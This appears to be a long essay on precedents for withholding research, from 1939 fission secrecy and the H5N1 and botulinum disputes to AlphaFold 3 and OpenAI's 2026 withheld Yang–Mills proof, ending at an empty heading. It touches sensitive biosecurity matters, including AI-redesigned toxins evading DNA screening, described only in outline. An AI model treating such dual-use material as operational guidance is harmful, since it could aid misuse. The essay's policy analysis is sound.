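The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began worrying about nuclear explosives in 1933, before anyone knew how to make them. He had the idea of a chain reaction, in which a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, enters another nucleus and frees more neutrons that do the same. Weart recounts in the 1976 history *Scientists with a secret* that Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable, suspected Szilard of wanting money and disliked the idea of secrecy.

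In January 1939, physicists in New York learned that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. A chain reaction would be possible if each fission released enough new neutrons. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work secret, and Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst. In March, German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi then agreed to go along with the majority of the group and asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to delay papers the Columbia physicists had already submitted.

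On 31 March, Szilard and his friends cabled a plan to Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, which would establish who was first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. In the meantime, the physicists would share manuscripts with cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, joined the plan. Tate saw nearly every important American physics paper, so he could put anyone working on fission in touch with the group. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and the organisers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate.

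Joliot refused to join the secrecy agreement. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official account of the bomb project, attributes his refusal to a single letter that an American journal had printed before everyone joined. Weart, who had the cables and later interviews with the participants, gives a fuller explanation. A misleading news release had convinced the French that the key facts were already leaking in America. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact promoted by two refugees, and they needed to publish first to win money for nuclear power. Joliot also objected to secrecy on principle.

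The French team's refusal alone was enough to defeat the plan. On 22 April, *Nature* printed the team's estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but many physicists concluded from the paper that a chain reaction was a real prospect. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and both countries began official research.

Over the next year, a few American physicists held back papers one at a time. The most consequential result was Fermi and Herbert Anderson's finding, in spring 1940, that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. A nuclear reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, but George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, eventually asked him to withhold it. Later that year, German physicists measured carbon themselves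 and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Secrecy gave the Americans so much time here because the German physicists had made a mistake and had no published figure to correct it with. The Americans would probably have lost this advantage if Columbia had announced that carbon was suitable, even without saying how anyone had measured it, because the German physicists would then have had good reason to repeat their experiment.

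Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, turned these separate decisions into a system. According to Smyth, Breit proposed a censorship committee in April 1940 at a meeting of the National Research Council, a body that advises the American government on science. By that summer, journal editors were sending Breit uranium papers they were unsure about publishing. He circulated them to a subcommittee of six and told the editors its decisions. Taking part was voluntary, and the government did not run the committee. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates and a note on the authors' public spirit. Szilard had wanted to go further and pay young physicists for withholding their work, because they had not yet made their names.

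The system began too late to stop one important paper. In June 1940, the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson on neptunium, a new element that forms when uranium absorbs neutrons. The discovery was the first step towards plutonium, which was used in one of the two atomic bombs dropped in 1945, but McMillan and Abelson had not seen the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested against the publication, which helped to settle the argument in Breit's favour.

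The plutonium papers show how the arrangement preserved credit. The *Physical Review* received the first, *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium* (Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues, 1946), on 28 January 1941, and received a second, which confirmed the discovery, in March. It printed both in April 1946. A note beneath the first gave the date of receipt and explained that the authors had voluntarily withheld the letter until the end of the war. Seaborg and McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

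APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) reproduces correspondence about the papers' release. In March 1946, Tate had 18 withheld letters and articles ready to print and asked Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society, whether to go ahead. Condon thought more delay would only slow research, but advised Tate to make every possible check because of the public alarm over spies. Richard Tolman, who had led the committee on declassifying the bomb project's research, replied that neither author nor editor had a legal duty to consult anyone, though a prudent editor would. Smyth's account had already described plutonium to the public by then. Tate believed the withheld papers gave away nothing more, and printing them mainly settled who had discovered what.

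This is the closest precedent for establishing priority without disclosure, but it did not certify the discovery. Breit's subcommittee judged whether a paper was dangerous, so its work was an early form of pre-publication review. The *Physical Review* published nothing about plutonium for five years, and nobody outside the secret could rely on the discovery or dispute it. The silence may still have been informative. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, quotes a claim that Soviet scientists became convinced of an American bomb project partly because no American had responded to a Soviet discovery. The source is weak, though the inference would have been easy to make.

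### Bird flu, 2011 to 2012

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that seldom infects people but is often deadly when it does. In 2011, two laboratories reported altered versions that could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team, based in Wisconsin and Tokyo, submitted its paper to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health funded both teams' work.

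In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the American government, recommended that journals publish the general conclusions of manuscripts on H5N1 flu without the methods and other details needed to repeat the experiments. It had never given such advice before. The board wanted health authorities to know that H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals, which had been uncertain, without telling anyone how to make such a virus. If the journals' reviewers had approved the full manuscripts, readers would have received conclusions that reviewers had checked against methods the readers could not see.

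CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that the advice was not binding, but both journals held the papers. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that *Nature* and *Science* agreed in principle to cut the details if the American government found a way to share them with the scientists who needed them. In February 2012, experts meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing the papers in full. The researchers presented unpublished data at the meeting and then revised their manuscripts.

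The board met again on 29 and 30 March and changed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. The majority concluded that the papers did not appear to describe a virus that was both highly lethal to ferrets and able to spread between them through the air. They thought the details could help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. They also feared that other countries would see the United States as hiding useful health information and would cooperate less.

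The six dissenters, who had read the same manuscripts and heard the same briefings as the majority, believed that Fouchier's paper would directly help someone misuse the research in the near future. They also doubted that wild viruses would evolve the way laboratory ones did, or that existing monitoring could catch a highly contagious strain before it spread. Both papers appeared in full, Kawaoka's in May and Fouchier's in June, about half a year after the board first advised against full publication.

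The compromise depended on a system for sharing the details with selected readers, which nobody had built. NSABB called the need for one urgent and said that many of the obstacles were legal, but did not list them. Part of the difficulty was that the people who needed the details included flu researchers and health officials around the world, especially where H5N1 was already circulating among birds. Somebody would have had to decide which of them qualified and bind them to secrecy under the laws of many countries. The details would probably have leaked if the list of recipients had been long enough to be useful, and a short list drawn up in Washington would have caused the resentment that the board feared.

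The timing made this harder, because the American government had about three months to devise a system while two finished papers awaited publication and news of the experiments was already public. The board concluded that institutions should identify such problems early in a project, before there is a manuscript. In AI, that would mean agreeing on reviewers, a secure room and rules for access before a laboratory has a method to submit.

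### A supposed new botulinum toxin, 2013 to 2015

Botulinum toxin, which certain bacteria produce, causes paralysis by blocking signals from nerves. Doctors treat the poisoning with antitoxins, which contain antibodies against particular types of the toxin. Scientists had identified seven types by 1970. In October 2013, researchers at the California Department of Public Health reported an eighth, which they had found while investigating a case of botulism in a baby and called type H.

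The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* printed the discovery of the new toxin without its gene sequence, the genetic instructions for making the toxin. The journal normally required authors to put such sequences in a public database, but the Californian researchers had found that available antitoxins did not work against this toxin. Branswell reported in *Scientific American* that the journal planned to add the sequence once somebody had developed an antitoxin. The journal's deputy editor, David Hooper, said the discovery was important enough to tell scientists about at once. Fouchier, whose own paper had been part of the H5N1 dispute, asked why the researchers had not waited.

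The authors and editors decided to withhold the sequence. A commentary printed with the discovery could easily have led readers to believe that the American government had approved this decision, because it stated that a government committee had reviewed and approved the manuscripts. *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* (Korch, 2014) corrected this on behalf of the US health department. Officials had spoken with one of the researchers, but they had not seen the manuscripts, had no authority to approve them and had not recommended withholding the sequence.

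Other botulism researchers soon objected. The Californian laboratory was withholding both the bacteria and the sequence, so nobody else could find out whether the toxin was new or whether existing treatments worked against it. *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H* (Johnson, 2014), a letter to the journal, called the toxin a "purported" new type. According to KRCU's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) waited two years for the bacteria.

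Once the CDC had the bacteria, its tests in mice and nerve cells showed that the antitoxin in the government's emergency stockpile neutralised the botulinum toxin. The supposed type H was a natural hybrid of types A and F, and the part that antibodies recognise closely resembled type A. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration had to work out the gene sequence again for themselves, and published it in December 2014, 14 months after the original report. The CDC and its partners at the University of Wisconsin published their full results in June 2015.

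The Californian researchers had not necessarily been careless. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, told CIDRAP that they had used an older military antitoxin that may have been weaker, though she called this a guess. *Immunological Characterization and Neutralizing Ability of Monoclonal Antibodies Directed Against Botulinum Neurotoxin* (Fan, Barash and colleagues, 2016), by members of the original team and others, still called the toxin type H and argued that existing antitoxins worked only in large amounts relative to the toxin. The two groups continued to disagree about how well the antitoxins worked, but by then each could test the other's claims.

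The journal would print the sequence once an antitoxin existed, but whether one already did depended on the disputed claim. If the CDC was right, the stockpile already held an antitoxin on the day the paper came out, but nobody outside the Californian laboratory could show this without the bacteria. An AI journal could make the same mistake by promising to release a training method once it no longer gave its owner an advantage. If the claimed saving came from a badly tuned comparison, the method had never given an advantage, and outsiders could not find that out while it stayed secret.

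Paul Keim, a geneticist who had chaired the NSABB during the H5N1 dispute, wrote in a commentary on the CDC study that the journal had been right to warn people without printing the sequence. Keim also approved of sending the bacteria only to vetted laboratories, but thought those laboratories could have received the bacteria sooner, perhaps even before publication, and could have been given the sequence in confidence. To stop researchers from using secrecy against their competitors, Keim suggested leaving the data with a third party that had no stake in the matter, or setting a deadline for its release. The delay came mostly from withholding material from qualified colleagues, which the public danger did not require.

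### Google's breast-screening system, 2020

The AI papers that caused similar disputes in *Nature* did not describe an obvious weapon. In January 2020, a Google team reported an AI system that could outperform radiologists in some settings at finding breast cancer on X-ray images. The team did not release the code, and the licences for the two large sets of patient images it used prevented it from sharing them.

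In October, *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues, 2020) listed what a reader would need to repeat the training. The system combined three neural networks. Of the 16 basic settings that applied, such as how quickly each network learned and how many passes it made through the data, eight were missing from Google's paper and one was unclear. The paper also left out how the team had randomly altered images during training, which can considerably affect how well a system performs. As partial remedies, the critics suggested that Google could have released the code with a small artificial data set, or published the system's prediction for each image alongside the correct answer so that others could at least check the statistics.

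In their reply to the critics, Google's researchers (McKinney, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2020) cited the risks of releasing patients' data widely and unsettled questions of legal liability when AI is used in health care. They added that a trained model can inadvertently reveal facts about the data behind it. These concerns had little to do with rivals or attackers. They are good reasons to withhold images and perhaps the trained model, but weaker ones for leaving out a learning rate. Haibe-Kains and colleagues had already warned against using privacy to distract from the requirement to release code.

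### AlphaFold 3, 2024

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA and possible drugs. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which uses the program to look for medicines, described it in *Nature* in May 2024 but withheld the code and the weights. Scientists could use AlphaFold 3 only through a website that allowed ten predictions a day, for non-commercial work, on a restricted range of molecules.

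Roland Dunbrack, a protein structure researcher at Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia who reviewed the paper, asked repeatedly for the code and never got it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). Reviewers instead received pseudocode, an outline of the algorithm that a computer cannot run. *Nature* therefore approved the paper on weaker evidence than a certified bare result requires.

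Anyone could run a limited black-box test of AlphaFold 3 on its website by submitting a protein whose structure was known and comparing the prediction with it. But the website did not accept molecules resembling new drugs, which were the subject of one of the paper's central claims. Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues wrote in an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months, and that even then researchers might not be able to tell whether they had reproduced the original. They thought the paper disclosed only as much as would suit an announcement on a company website.

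*Nature* and the company gave different reasons for the secrecy. Magdalena Skipper, the journal's editor-in-chief, told Retraction Watch that the journal considers many factors in decisions about code, including the implications for biosecurity. The company had said that the website balanced researchers' access against its commercial interests, according to a *Nature* news report reprinted by Human Progress. An opinion article from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology pointed out the mismatch. A journal required to state its reason for each exception would have had to choose between the two explanations.

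After more than 500 scientists had signed the letter, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months. The letter later passed 1,000 signatures, according to GEN, a biotechnology magazine. DeepMind released the code and weights on 11 November 2024, according to Isomorphic Labs, about six months after the paper. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics could get the weights, and they had to request them. Public pressure worked partly because the company could satisfy academics without giving the program to other drug companies. A laboratory that withholds a general training method cannot make such a concession as easily, because its rivals could use whatever it released to academics.

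### Tiered access at *Science*, 2025

In October 2025, *Science* published a paper by researchers at Microsoft under the kind of arrangement that the American government had failed to create for H5N1. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check each order against known dangerous sequences. The paper reported that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that the software missed them.

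The work began with a case study for a workshop in October 2023. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and two colleagues used AI to redesign a known toxin and sent the sequences to four DNA companies to see whether the companies' checks would catch them. Almost all got through, according to The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Greg McKelvey, who then led biosecurity work at the US National Security Council, came to the workshop with a copy of the paper and advised the researchers not to distribute it.

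The researchers treated the problem like a newly found flaw in computer security. For ten months they worked in confidence with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and officials to improve the screening software, and they published only once the improvements were in wide use. According to Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025), a non-profit called the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) holds the data and code that remained sensitive, sorted into tiers by how dangerous they are. Researchers who want access give their name, employer and purpose. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality.

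IBBIS can release the withheld material once the danger has passed, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS closes. The researchers gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. They believe this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed tiered access to dangerous information.

This was easier than sharing the H5N1 papers. The researchers wanted the restrictions and had almost two years to prepare them, and a private organisation could start work without waiting for a government. DNA companies and biosecurity specialists most needed the details, and they were a fairly small group that was easy to identify. The scheme also follows Keim's advice to use a third party, although the researchers who supplied the data also supplied the money. It has no fixed date for releasing everything, so its value to science depends on how readily the committee admits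 critics as well as allies.

### What made withholding work

| Case | What the researchers withheld | Who decided | Who could check it meanwhile | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium letters | The whole discovery | The authors and the journal, within a voluntary system | Physicists inside the secret | About five years |
| H5N1 | Nothing in the end, after advice to cut the methods | The journals, on a government board's advice | Journal reviewers and the board | About half a year |
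| Botulinum toxin | Gene sequence, and at first the bacteria | The authors and the journal | At first nobody outside the laboratory | 14 months for the sequence |
| Breast screening | Code, some settings and patient images | Google and the journal | Nobody could repeat the training | No end date |
| AlphaFold 3 | Code and weights | The companies and the journal | Anyone, through a limited website | About six months |
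| AI-designed proteins | Sensitive data and code | The authors and the journal, after consulting officials and experts | Researchers whom a committee approves | No end date, but release possible when the danger passes |

Withholding information improved safety most in wartime physics and in the 2025 protein study. In both cases, a small number of people controlled the information, agreed on the danger, and knew what would end the secrecy. For the physicists that was the end of the war, and for most of the protein study it was better screening software. Horvitz and his colleagues wanted to prevent misuse of the protein research, while the physicists wanted to slow a rival programme in Germany. The physicists' aim is closer to that of people who support secrecy in capability research.

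AI capability research partly meets the first condition. Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, so few people know the methods that matter at that scale. But the physicists needed every leading laboratory to take part, and Joliot's refusal was enough to end their attempt in 1939. DeepSeek played a similar role when it published its method for R1. AI also has no equivalent of Tate, because researchers can post a paper online the same day, whereas American physicists in 1940 had to go through a handful of editors to publish.

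There is little agreement about the danger in the case of AI. Even in physics, agreement came slowly. Fermi, Niels Bohr and Joliot all thought in 1939 that a bomb was unlikely, and American journals accepted general censorship only as France was falling to the German army. Sacks's reaction to Amodei's call for an AI slowdown shows how much people still disagree. It is also harder to link the danger of AI to a single paper. Horvitz and his colleagues could show that particular sequences got past particular software. The one-third method, however, would make every use of AI cheaper, good and bad, and reviewers would have to guess how much it added to the risk.

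Capability research has no natural end date, so a journal that withheld methods would have to choose a date for publishing them. No one can announce that the race between laboratories is over, as governments announced the end of the war, and no software update would make a training method harmless. The botulinum case is another reason to prefer a fixed date to a condition, because a condition can depend on a claim that only the laboratory can test.

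Tiered access also depends on expert readers who can safely see the details, and capability research often lacks them. DNA companies needed the protein data to improve their screening and had no use for it as a weapon. But most expert readers of a training method work for rivals, so a scheme like the one at IBBIS would suit a laboratory worried about criminals much better than one worried about competitors.

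In 1939, Joliot's team needed to publish first to attract funding, so secrecy would have hurt them financially, whereas an AI company can profit from it. Such a company will be easier to persuade to join a secrecy scheme than Joliot was, but getting the method out of it later will be harder, unless the journal already holds the method in a deposit that it has the right to open.

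## The withheld and unexplained AI proofs of autumn 2026

In September and October 2026, OpenAI announced several hundred results in mathematics and physics that its AI models had produced. It gave one proof to a chosen committee, and nobody else could read it for about a month. It published hundreds of others in full, but did not name the model or release the prompts, the instructions people had given it. These results matter here because experts had to decide in public whether to accept work whose text was withheld or whose origin was unexplained. They are not capability research, because none of them shows a rival how to build a stronger AI system.

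### A proof in the hands of five physicists

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe the forces between subatomic particles, and its predictions match experiments very closely. Mathematicians still wanted a proof that the theory is consistent without simplifying approximations. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for proving that the theory exists in this strict sense and that it predicts no massless particles, a property known as the mass gap.

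In *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, Woit quotes OpenAI as saying that its models wrote a proof of existence on 9 September and a proof for quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force, on 18 September. OpenAI said that because the work was long and complex, it waited to announce the results until it had translated the existence proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It finished the translation on 16 October and made the announcement on 26 October.

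OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee led by David Gross, a Nobel laureate at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026) lists the other members as Michael Douglas and Arthur Jaffe of Harvard, Igor Klebanov of Princeton and Nikita Nekrasov of Stony Brook. According to Hindustan Times, they wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing anything.

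OpenAI posted its other two discoveries that day but not the physics result, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. It left the mathematics result for anyone to explain. The other was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about the minimum time computers need to solve certain hard problems, and OpenAI asked a group that included the hypothesis's originators to write explanations of it. OpenAI said it would seek no academic credit for any of the three discoveries, and left the expert groups to make sure earlier researchers were credited.

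On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, it published about a million lines of Lean code but withheld the prose proof, which its members said they "do not claim to fully understand". The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban, a researcher at Rutgers University, developed in the 1980s. In *Proof by OpenAI of the Existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), the committee criticised how the earlier human work had been credited.

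About a month after the announcement, the committee released the full text. Woit reports in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the committee defended its earlier secrecy but released the text because of the controversy. The released material that Woit describes does not explain how OpenAI got its model to find the proof.

| When | What outsiders could see | What they still lacked |
|---|---|---|
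| 26 October | The announcement and the committee's names | The proof, the Lean code and the exact theorem |
| About 10 November | Lean code for pure Yang–Mills theory, which leaves out matter particles, and an assessment of it | The 1,147-page text, and everything on quantum chromodynamics |
| About a month after the announcement | The full text, with incomplete assessments of the other theories | An account of how the model found the proof |

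### Whether chosen experts should read a proof first

The main opposition came from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a group of nine researchers including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. AGMAI says that OpenAI had approached some of them about an advisory board, and that they set up an independent, unpaid group instead. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, adds that, apart from obvious confidentiality requirements, they signed nothing that limits what they can say in public.

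In September, AGMAI asked mathematicians how AI companies should release results and received over 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. It also restates the field's norm that authors should understand a paper's argument, have checked it themselves and take responsibility for it. Nobody had done all of that for the Yang–Mills proof when OpenAI announced it.

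On 25 October, the day before the announcement, AGMAI advised companies against showing results to selected experts first. IT之家, drawing on interviews by The Verge, reports that AGMAI objected because selective access lets companies benefit from the prestige of the chosen researchers, gives some people a head start, risks bias in the selection and can cause needless delay. AGMAI wanted companies to post results on a preprint server with any formal proof, and to pay for work on understanding them. After the announcement, it asked OpenAI to publish the physics text and code immediately. OpenAI had said it was waiting for the Lean translation, which by its own account it had finished ten days earlier.

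The committee replied that it had neither expected nor asked for the proof, and thought it "our responsibility to check it carefully before distributing it". It compared itself to arXiv's moderators, who look over papers before posting them. A commenter on Woit's blog objected that moderators do not publish extraordinary titles and abstracts while withholding the papers. The objection seems right, because checking first would have protected the public from a false claim if OpenAI had kept quiet until the committee finished. Once OpenAI had made the claim, withholding the proof mainly protected the claim from criticism.

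The need for expert explanation is a better reason to involve a committee, since few people can understand 1,147 pages written by a machine. But the computer scientists got the same opportunity without exclusive access. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, asked why OpenAI could not release the physics proof and appoint a group to explain it at the same time. Withholding the prose also achieved little once the code was public. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit reports that within hours other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanations from the Lean files.

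Some researchers welcomed a slower release. Constantin Kogler, of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, preferred three results to the hundreds OpenAI had posted earlier in October, but saw no reason to let only a few famous scientists read the three. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, thought somebody would be unhappy whatever OpenAI did.

The committee's standing influenced how people received the result. Newspapers reported its verdict while the prose was still secret, and most readers had no other way to judge. Woit pointed out that only one of the five members, Jaffe, was an expert on constructing such theories rigorously.

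### What a Lean check certifies

A Lean file contains definitions, a statement of the theorem and a proof. A small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. Anyone with the file can repeat the check, so they don't have to trust the person or model that wrote the proof.

The author could still assume, deliberately or by mistake, what they were supposed to prove. Lean allows a placeholder, written "sorry", for a missing proof, and it allows extra assumptions called axioms. But it can also list every such gap or assumption a theorem depends on, so checkers can rule this out without reading a million lines.

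Mathematicians still have to read the theorem and the definitions behind it. When OpenAI announced ten earlier results in August, SiliconANGLE (2026) explained that a mathematician must confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters. Most of the Gross committee's work was of this kind, so the committee could accept the proof without fully understanding it.

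The hardest judgement concerned the word "existence". Physicists build approximate versions of Yang–Mills theory on a grid and study what happens as the grid becomes finer. A compactness argument shows that some limit exists, but may establish little else about it. According to Woit, OpenAI's proof is of this kind, and the official description of the prize problem excludes such proofs unless they also establish further properties of the limit. Jaffe, who wrote that description with Witten, was on the committee that judged the proof to have solved the first half of the problem.

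A commenter on Woit's October post had raised the related concern that a proof might construct a theory whose particles do not interact, in a form complicated enough to hide this. The commenter knew of no standard list of checks to rule this out. These disputes are about what the theorem means and do not call the Lean check into question. Outsiders could not argue about them properly until they could read the exact statement.

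The committee's first assessment, in November, covered only pure Yang–Mills theory. OpenAI's announcement had also covered quantum chromodynamics and a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particles. When the rest appeared, Woit objected that the supposed completion lacked the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass in the Standard Model. For a month, readers could not tell which parts of the announcement anyone had checked.

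### When the code and the paper disagree

A Lean check covers only the proof in the Lean file, which may differ from the proof in the accompanying paper. The two differed for OpenAI's first big result of the autumn, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof that a smooth fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can develop a singularity (a point where the equations break down) in finite time. The Lean version took another 17 hours to produce and verify, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

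Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two. They first illustrated the problem using school algebra. They gave a chatbot the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, along with a wrong proof that factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x + 1)(x − 1)². When asked to translate the argument into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that the code had passed might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

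In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma limits the size of a function and its first m derivatives by using the first m + 4 derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean theorem is weaker because it requires m + 5 derivatives to reach the same conclusion. The difference arises because the paper adds up a series whose terms shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, while the code uses a fourth power. Bastounis and colleagues also found that the paper and the code had different formulas and different proofs for an estimate of pressure.

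They do not say that the paper is wrong. The Lean code shows that the theorem is true, but the paper's own argument still needs ordinary peer review. OpenAI told Hindustan Times that its models might have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem would still hold, but a mathematician who used the paper's stronger lemma would be relying on a claim that Lean had not checked.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. The theorem concerns all possible texts, so careful people can still match one paper to one file. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem*, had AI agents write 126,367 lines of Lean in 63 days under human supervision, with a shared plan to keep the statements from drifting. They corrected several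 conditions and error bounds in the published human proof. Translation can therefore improve a text, if someone records the differences.

### Hundreds of open proofs from an unnamed model

In September, OpenAI said that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, without saying which ones. Mathematicians complained that they could not verify the claim, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results.

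OpenAI described part of the method. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company released ten summaries of the model's reasoning and figures on how many problems it had tried. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's top subscription service. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* gives the number of problems posed as roughly 4,000 and says most results followed one fixed procedure. OpenAI did not name the model, and Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that it did not publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem.

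Readers could check a theorem from its proof, and for about 42 percent of the main results they could also run Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. But they had to rely on OpenAI's account of how the model had found the proofs. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said people should treat that account as unverified until OpenAI released the model and others could repeat the results.

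OpenAI's figure of three hours per result may understate the time behind each published family. If the model spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, the total comes to about 32 hours for each of the 372 published families. Outsiders also cannot work out the model's success rate by dividing 372 by 4,000, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough.

Open proofs let others find mistakes and use the ideas. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, after a sign error was found in one proof, and revised 14 more. Readers could also tell new ideas from old ones without seeing the prompts. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examines the manuscripts for new mathematical tools and finds, for example, a way of studying a system of many electrons by supposing that someone has made blurred observations of their positions. It also finds that a manuscript on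 fluids that can perform any computation combines several known constructions.

Many mathematicians were still unhappy. Some told The Verge that they had found nonsensical explanations and results that others had already proved, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, rejected the release altogether. AHM (2026) called posting over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power". OpenAI had followed much of AGMAI's advice on publication, but not its request to stop using private models for such work. AGMAI fears that these models will create two tiers of mathematics, with the companies ahead of everyone else, according to The Indian Express.

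### How much authors should explain

Woit published *A Modest Proposal* the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement. In it, he demanded that mathematicians explain how they used AI agents, including details of the agents, training data, prompts and dates. Mathematicians could then treat a result that came from typing "solve problem X" differently from one that took original human work.

The dates would also help settle disputes over priority. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on Navier–Stokes for a year with some help from AI. Mathematicians asked whether OpenAI had learned anything about the pair's unpublished work, perhaps through Buckmaster's use of its products. OpenAI denies seeing that work, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). Even a thorough computer check of a proof cannot show whether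 it did.

Commenters on Woit's post asked why AI should face a stricter rule than people. They argued that mathematicians don't have to document the moment they have an idea, and that a computer-checked proof is already easier to verify than most research. Woit answered that the rule was meant to help the field cope with powerful new tools, and that reproducibility was a side issue. Others doubted that the companies would comply, since mathematicians have little leverage over them. Even complete instructions would be of limited use to people who can't afford to follow them. Woit cites an estimate that OpenAI spent more than $10 million on Navier–Stokes.

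Some researchers already voluntarily disclose what AI contributed to their papers. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026) states that the main ideas came from its human authors, names the models that helped, and lists the seven lemmas and propositions that AI proved. The Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt went further and marked every paragraph of a paper as human or AI-written, with links to the prompts. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* praises the openness but warns that labelling every paragraph takes a lot of time. A statement like the one in the Yang-Mills-Higgs paper takes a few paragraphs and would answer most questions about credit.

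Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, asks for much more. Mossel's target is the claim that a model can reason its way to new science, which others should be able to prove wrong. They cannot do so if the answer might have been in private training data, if the company keeps updating the model, or if nobody outside knows how much the prompts gave away. Unreported failures can also make a model look more able than it is. Mossel would therefore require four things to be public:

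- the code that trained the model
- the full training data, in searchable form
- the model's design and weights
- every prompt and response that led to the discovery

AGMAI asked for far less. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, it wanted quick publication and details of the model, the prompts and the computing power. A company could supply all of these without revealing how it trained the model, whereas Mossel's first three items would give a rival most of what it needed to copy the model.

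### From proofs to training methods

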